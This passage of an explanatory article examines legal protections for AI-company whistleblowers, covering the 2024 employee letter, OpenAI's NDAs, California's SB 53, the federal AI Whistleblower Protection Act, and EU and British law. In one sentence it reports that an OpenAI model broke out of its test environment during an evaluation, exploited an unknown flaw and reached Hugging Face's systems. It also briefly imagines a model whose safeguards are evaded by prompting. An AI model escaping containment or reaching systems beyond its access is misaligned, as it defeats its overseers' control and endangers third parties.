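OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a new safety committee led by board members and the company's own safety leaders. The hotline, which had opened about two months before the letter, partly met the signatories' request. They wanted a channel that employees could verify was anonymous and that also reached regulators and an independent body. Daniel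 Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who helped organise the letter, told CNN that outsiders couldn't easily tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments. Google did not comment.

Some sympathetic readers found the letter thin on specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in The New York Times' story about the group. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories didn't say more because their agreements with their employers forbade it.

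That explanation accounts well for the missing facts. Kokotajlo had said he was still under confidentiality obligations, and the current employees presumably had similar ones. It accounts less well for Platformer's other complaint, that such letters contain little about what safe development would involve in practice. The signatories could have described the tests they wanted before a model's release without revealing anything confidential. They may have left this out because thirteen people could agree more easily on the freedom to speak than on what to say. Platformer still concluded that AI workers should be able to talk openly about the risks they see.

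A harsher critic wrote for CASMI, a centre at Northwestern University that studies the safety of machine intelligence. The critic was moved by the former OpenAI employees' wish for protection but thought they should start by standing up on their own. In the critic's view, they were smart people who would always find something to do, even if OpenAI took all their money.

The named signatories have indeed done well. Nanda leads a research team at Google DeepMind, Ziegler and another signatory, William Saunders, work at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But they had rare skills that several employers wanted, and signing the letter didn't require them to leak anything, so their careers are weak evidence about what would happen to a less sought-after employee who gave confidential test results to a newspaper. Signing was also a lot to ask of Kokotajlo,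 who had already put most of his family's wealth at risk.

### Her second panel and the complaint to the SEC

Halgand-Mishra doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the letter. Her prediction in Perugia overlaps with the signatories' argument that employees know things the public can't otherwise find out, but she made it more than six weeks before they published the letter, and it doesn't show what she thinks of their four requests. She could share their concern and still doubt, for example, that a company's voluntary promise would do much to protect a whistleblower.

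She had an obvious chance to discuss the letter later that month. Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), an American journalists' association, held its annual conference in Anaheim, California, from 20 to 23 June. Halgand-Mishra appeared there with Erika Cheung, the other Theranos whistleblower, and Garance Burke, an Associated Press investigative reporter. Their panel was almost certainly "How can we prepare for AI whistleblowers?", an hour-long session scheduled for the afternoon of Saturday 22 June (IRE, 2024).

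The Signals Network (TSN) promised to post an audio recording, but none seems to be publicly available. Its short summary in *OpenAI whistleblowers’ complaint to the SEC & our new Chief of Staff* (2024) mentions the motives of AI whistleblowers, the risks they face and the measures that could protect them, but doesn't attribute any particular view to Halgand-Mishra. The letter was less than three weeks old at the time and may well have come up.

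The same July newsletter led with a new complaint, in which whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI had made employees sign NDAs waiving their federal right to whistleblower rewards. According to Transformer, the agreements also appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. This was a more serious accusation than the one about equity, because a worker who needs his employer's permission to contact a regulator can't safely report even a clear violation of the law, whereas a ban on public criticism mainly protects the company's reputation. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to stop anyone from going to regulators.

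Gibson, not Halgand-Mishra, gave TSN's response, though Halgand-Mishra may well have agreed with it. Gibson called the news "awful, but not surprising" and said AI regulation was "doomed to fail" unless it protected people inside the companies. She argued that they know best what is going wrong and how to fix it, so silencing them endangers everyone. She had already made this argument in an article about AI regulation in The Signals Network's *News from TSN*. The July newsletter also announced that TSN's new chief of staff, Kate Miller, would serve as interim executive director while Halgand-Mishra was on parental leave.

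Gibson overstated two things. She called the NDAs illegal, but that was the whistleblowers' allegation, and the SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on their complaint. She also said everyone agreed that AI needed regulation, while AI companies were opposing a California bill that would have regulated them. Her main argument doesn't depend on either claim. A regulator that relies on companies to describe their own models will have trouble noticing what they leave out.

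The complaint got the attention of Congress. Five senators wrote to Altman that July, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on how employees can raise concerns, which it said had long existed internally. The policy forbids retaliation and states that employees have the right to report to government agencies such as the SEC. OpenAI expanded it in January 2026.

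Transformer wrote in late 2025 that OpenAI's policy gave little detail about how the company would protect people who used it. Reports went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any resulting lawsuit. Most staff were at-will employees, whom OpenAI could dismiss without giving a reason, and dismissal could cost them large future payouts. AIWI raises similar concerns in its preliminary evaluation and adds that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, in which case an employee fired for using the policy might not be able to enforce it in court.

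Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, after people began discussing its severance agreements online, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said Anthropic would not enforce them and former employees were free to reveal that they had signed. By early 2026 Anthropic had shared details of its whistleblowing policy and promised to publish it, but OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published a full policy, according to AIWI. The Information, a technology news site, later described OpenAI's latest update as following similar steps by Anthropic, and suggested it could put pressure on other companies.

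The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, rates companies on whether they have made clear that their agreements can't stop employees from blowing the whistle about safety. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for saying so explicitly, and OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. The institute is one of TSN's donors, but anyone can check whether a company has published a statement. The scores are nearly a year old and measure what companies have promised, which may differ from how they treat someone who complains.

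AIWI wants companies to publish how many people use their internal channels and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had not committed to this by late 2025. One AI company responded to AIWI's campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic supported the California law that passed in 2025.

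Of the letter's four requests, the two companies have come closest to meeting the one about non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline, but it belongs to the company. Neither company appears to have promised not to retaliate against employees who publicly disclose confidential evidence of a danger after internal channels fail. A company can also reverse voluntary changes to its contracts unless the law prevents it.

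## What the law protects when an AI employee reports a danger

Halgand-Mishra's main published comment on whistleblower law dates from 2020 and concerns Europe. A directive the EU adopted in 2019 gave member states until the end of 2021 to write whistleblower protections into national law. She told the Italian newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano that the directive was not perfect but was "a great step in the right direction to protect journalists' sources". She didn't say what was wrong with it, but she urged citizens to be "extremely vigilant" while their parliaments adapted it. Most countries missed the deadline, and in March 2025 the EU's highest court fined five of them, including Germany, which was ordered to pay €34 million.

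Halgand-Mishra doesn't appear to have commented publicly on any law or bill written for AI insiders. The Signals Network (TSN) joined more than 20 groups in endorsing a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in *TSN Supports Bipartisan Legislation to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. In December 2025 it also signed a letter asking Congress not to override state AI laws. She presumably approved both, but her name is on neither. Jennifer Gibson, TSN's legal director in 2024, has said much more about these laws, but she now speaks for Psst.org, another whistleblower-support group, which she co-founded.

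### A dangerous release that may break no law

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests a new model and finds that, with a little prompting to get around its safeguards, it can plan cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. His company adds safeguards that he thinks anyone could evade, and prepares to release the model. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses nearly the same example, except that its company also misrepresents its test results in public. Without that misrepresentation, it is hard to name a law that the engineer's company has broken.

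No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points out that Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as aviation, nuclear power and mining, but none for AI. Two securities laws, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, might help the engineer if his company had misled investors, but it hasn't.

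State law is more useful to most whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies. It forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company, but the engineer has no violation to report. Courts in most states also stop employers from firing people for reasons that violate public policy, but Wilson and colleagues say courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statute the employer broke.

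If the company fires him for going to the government, he may therefore have no claim, and the company may have a claim against him under his NDA. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce NDAs against genuine whistleblowers, but he can't know in advance whether a court will do so in his case. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

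Unlike most whistleblower laws, New York's Labor Law and Illinois' whistleblower statute protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the only exception, but the Institute for Law & AI quotes the Illinois wording, which applies to every employee in the state.

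New York's RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to have no whistleblower clause. Its duties could still help insiders, because New York's Labor Law already protects employees who report violations of law, which would include breaches of the Act.

The engineer's situation could now arise in practice. Shortly before Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They consider it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk coming and warned the government.

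### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53 in 2025 partly to close this gap. The law, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk even if their company has broken no law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a risk that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft set the number of people at 100.

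Damage of tens of millions of dollars falls far short of the law's threshold, so the engineer would have to argue that an attack on infrastructure could seriously hurt more than 50 people. Even that might not be enough, because SB 53 counts only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The attack may not qualify if a criminal directs the model at each step.

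The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer qualifies because he ran the tests, but a colleague in sales who saw the results doesn't. The engineer can report the danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over him or authority to investigate. His employer can't use an NDA to stop him. If the company retaliates, he can sue and recover his lawyers' fees, and a court can order it to stop retaliating while the case continues.

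Gibson has called these protections "limited" and "ambiguous". At an October 2025 webinar, she objected that the law covers only people "working on catastrophic risk" and leaves out contractors (Wick, 2025, *Panel Highlights Growing Need for Whistleblower Protections Amid AI Boom*). Her description is accurate. The best defence of the narrow wording is political. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and some prominent opponents of that bill viewed SB 53 favourably. The Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53's drafters were clearly trying to minimise controversy. That explains why the law omits contractors, but it still leaves a contractor who finds the same flaw as a covered employee without these protections.

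Another part of SB 53 may protect more people. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the engineer's company had promised in its framework not to release a model that failed this kind of test, releasing it would break California law. He could report that without having to predict 50 casualties. His colleague in sales could probably report it too, under section 1102.5, an older law that isn't limited to safety staff.

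This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because an employee can't easily show that the company broke a promise to take "appropriate" precautions. The protection also doesn't cover reports about breaches of unpublished safety rules. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin wants federal law to protect people who report breaches of internal safety protocols, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as an example.

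### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal bill that TSN endorsed would help the engineer more than SB 53 does. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It covers any violation of federal law connected with AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar figure. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job.

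The engineer could take his test results to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or a manager with authority to act. No contract could waive his rights or force him into arbitration. If the company fired him, he could ask for his job back, twice his lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes his legal costs.

Under the bill, a whistleblower would first have to complain to the Labor Department, using the procedure that already applies to aviation workers. That procedure has a poor record. Wilson and colleagues report that the department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. To avoid such delays, the bill would let the whistleblower go to federal court, with a right to a jury, if the department hasn't decided within 180 days.

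Its most disputed words are "failure to appropriately respond". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that Congress should delete them because a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, which no comparable statute requires. The engineer's employer could point to its flimsy safeguards and say that it had responded.

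They are right that the phrase invites litigation, but they probably overstate the burden. The bill also protects reports of conduct that the whistleblower "reasonably believes" is a violation. The engineer shouldn't have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, only that he had good reason to think so, and his test results would be strong evidence of that. Deleting the phrase would still help him, because he wouldn't have to argue about it.

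A more serious problem is that the bill doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which Anthropic engineers have a median total pay of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether unvested shares count as lost pay. If a court counted only the cash portion, double back pay for a year would roughly equal one year's ordinary income, and the engineer could still lose shares worth several times his salary. OpenAI's exit agreements used the same threat of lost equity. Sayidali and colleagues think adding one sentence that names equity clawbacks as retaliation would fix this.

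The bill also does little for an engineer who is still deciding whether to report a danger. It would make his NDA unenforceable against a protected report, but his employer could still ask staff to sign NDAs that appear to forbid such reports, and many people would believe what they had signed. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding someone from reporting to the agency, including through a confidentiality agreement. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule for AI. Such rules depend on a regulator willing to enforce them, though, and the law firm Debevoise tells companies in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that the SEC has since given Rule 21F-17 less emphasis.

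The bill doesn't address immigration status, so employees on work visas could still lose the right to stay in the United States along with their jobs. It also doesn't cover outside researchers who test models without pay from the developer, so a company could cut off their access after an unwelcome finding.

### The bill's progress and the fight over state laws

PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed the bill as in committee in July 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress considers essential to pass. According to MeriTalk, the House approved its version on 22 July, while the Senate's was stalled. In mid-October the Senate version was still the one its Armed Services Committee had approved. Neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment appears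 to have become law by early December.

TSN has worried that Congress might pass whistleblower protections in exchange for preemption, a federal override of state AI laws. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter TSN signed in December 2025 along with Psst.org, Kokotajlo and Lessig, supports Grassley's bill but rejects any such deal. The signatories argued that safety laws define what employees can report, so a right to report violations means little if Congress has abolished those laws.

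This is a good argument for keeping SB 53 and California's older whistleblower statute. It works less well as a claim about Grassley's bill, because the only violations the bill covers are violations of federal law. Even if SB 53 survived, breaking it wouldn't count as a violation under the bill, which is why Gitau and colleagues want to add state AI laws. The bill's protection for reporting dangers that break no law would also survive preemption.

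TSN had good reason to expect such a deal. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, had also led the push in 2025 for a ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It included a section on whistleblower protections and would also have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). But on 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it, none of which would override stronger state laws.

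### Europe and Britain

An engineer in the company's Paris office would be in a stronger position. The directive that Halgand-Mishra praised covers breaches of EU law in listed areas. The EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act itself, from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Releasing a model with a known, serious safety failure could therefore be illegal in the EU, even if it broke no law in California.

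An employee covered by the EU's whistleblower directive can report inside the company, to a national authority, or through the whistleblowing channel of the EU's AI Office. An NDA can't take away the employee's rights. If the company dismisses the employee after the report, it has to prove it had another reason. The directive also covers contractors, volunteers and job applicants.

If the release didn't breach the AI Act or other EU law, the directive alone probably wouldn't protect him. French law would still help, because it also covers threats to the public interest. Other member states' laws differ, so Halgand-Mishra's advice to check how each parliament implemented the directive applies to AI insiders too.

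Google DeepMind is based in London, where British law has long protected workers who report dangers that break no law. The worker must reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk and that the report is in the public interest. An attack that shut down a hospital would count, but one that only cost companies money probably wouldn't. Any part of an agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure is void. Britain's newer restrictions on NDAs, in the Employment Rights Act 2025, add little for AI safety because they apply to agreements that silence workers about harassment and discrimination. The Act left their start date to later regulations.

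### Trade secrets and speculative dangers

Companies mainly object that broader protection would expose trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI takes this objection seriously. If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could learn a rival's methods by hiring one of its engineers. Publishing details of a dangerous capability might also help criminals reproduce it.

Wilson and colleagues reply that a whistleblower can often describe a danger without revealing how the company built the model. The finding that a model can plan a cyberattack isn't necessarily a trade secret, even if the training method is. When the evidence does include secrets, the whistleblower can give it to officials in confidence. They also say there are few known cases of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets. This answer is convincing for reports to the government but less so for reports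 to the press, because a reporter has no legal duty to keep the company's secrets, and the prompts that prove the engineer's claim could also show readers how to misuse the model.

A law protecting federal government employees has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and courts have had time to interpret it. This weakens the objection companies could raise that "danger" is too vague a standard. However, Bullock and Arnold expect the standard to exclude highly speculative fears about the future. The engineer has test results for an existing model, so he should be protected. A colleague who thinks the company's model three generations from now might escape human control probably wouldn't be, although loss of control was among the main worries of the people who signed the 2024 letter.

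### Why the press is the least protected route

If the engineer gave his test results to a newspaper, neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would protect him. The 2016 immunity for trade secrets wouldn't either, since it covers only disclosures to officials and lawyers and in sealed court filings. The ideal law that Wilson, Gibson and colleagues propose would keep the ban on disclosing trade secrets to the public. In 2024, TSN's legal team called for protecting tech workers who go to the press. TSN later endorsed Grassley's bill anyway, probably because a law that protects reports to the government is much better than none.

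Lawmakers have this preference because an official can check the engineer's claim in private, demand more documents and keep the dangerous details secret. If the engineer is wrong, the company suffers less harm. But an official can also ignore him, and the public would never know. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee said that going to journalists anonymously might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but that they would have preferred a more structured channel if one had existed.

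Gitau and colleagues propose a compromise. The law would protect a public disclosure if the employee had already reported the problem and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time, if he reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if he reasonably believed that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. The protection would not cover classified information. The EU directive already works roughly this way. It normally gives authorities three months to act before a whistleblower can go public, but lets him go public at once if the danger is imminent.

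They call protection for direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in US employment law, but federal employees already have a version of it. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal fired for telling a reporter about plans to cut security on flights. He had broken agency rules on sensitive information, but the court held that no statute had specifically prohibited his disclosure. Congress could give AI employees a similar right, with tighter limits to protect trade secrets.

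Until it does, an engineer who goes to the press will depend mostly on staying anonymous or, like MacGann, on his employer's fear of bad publicity.
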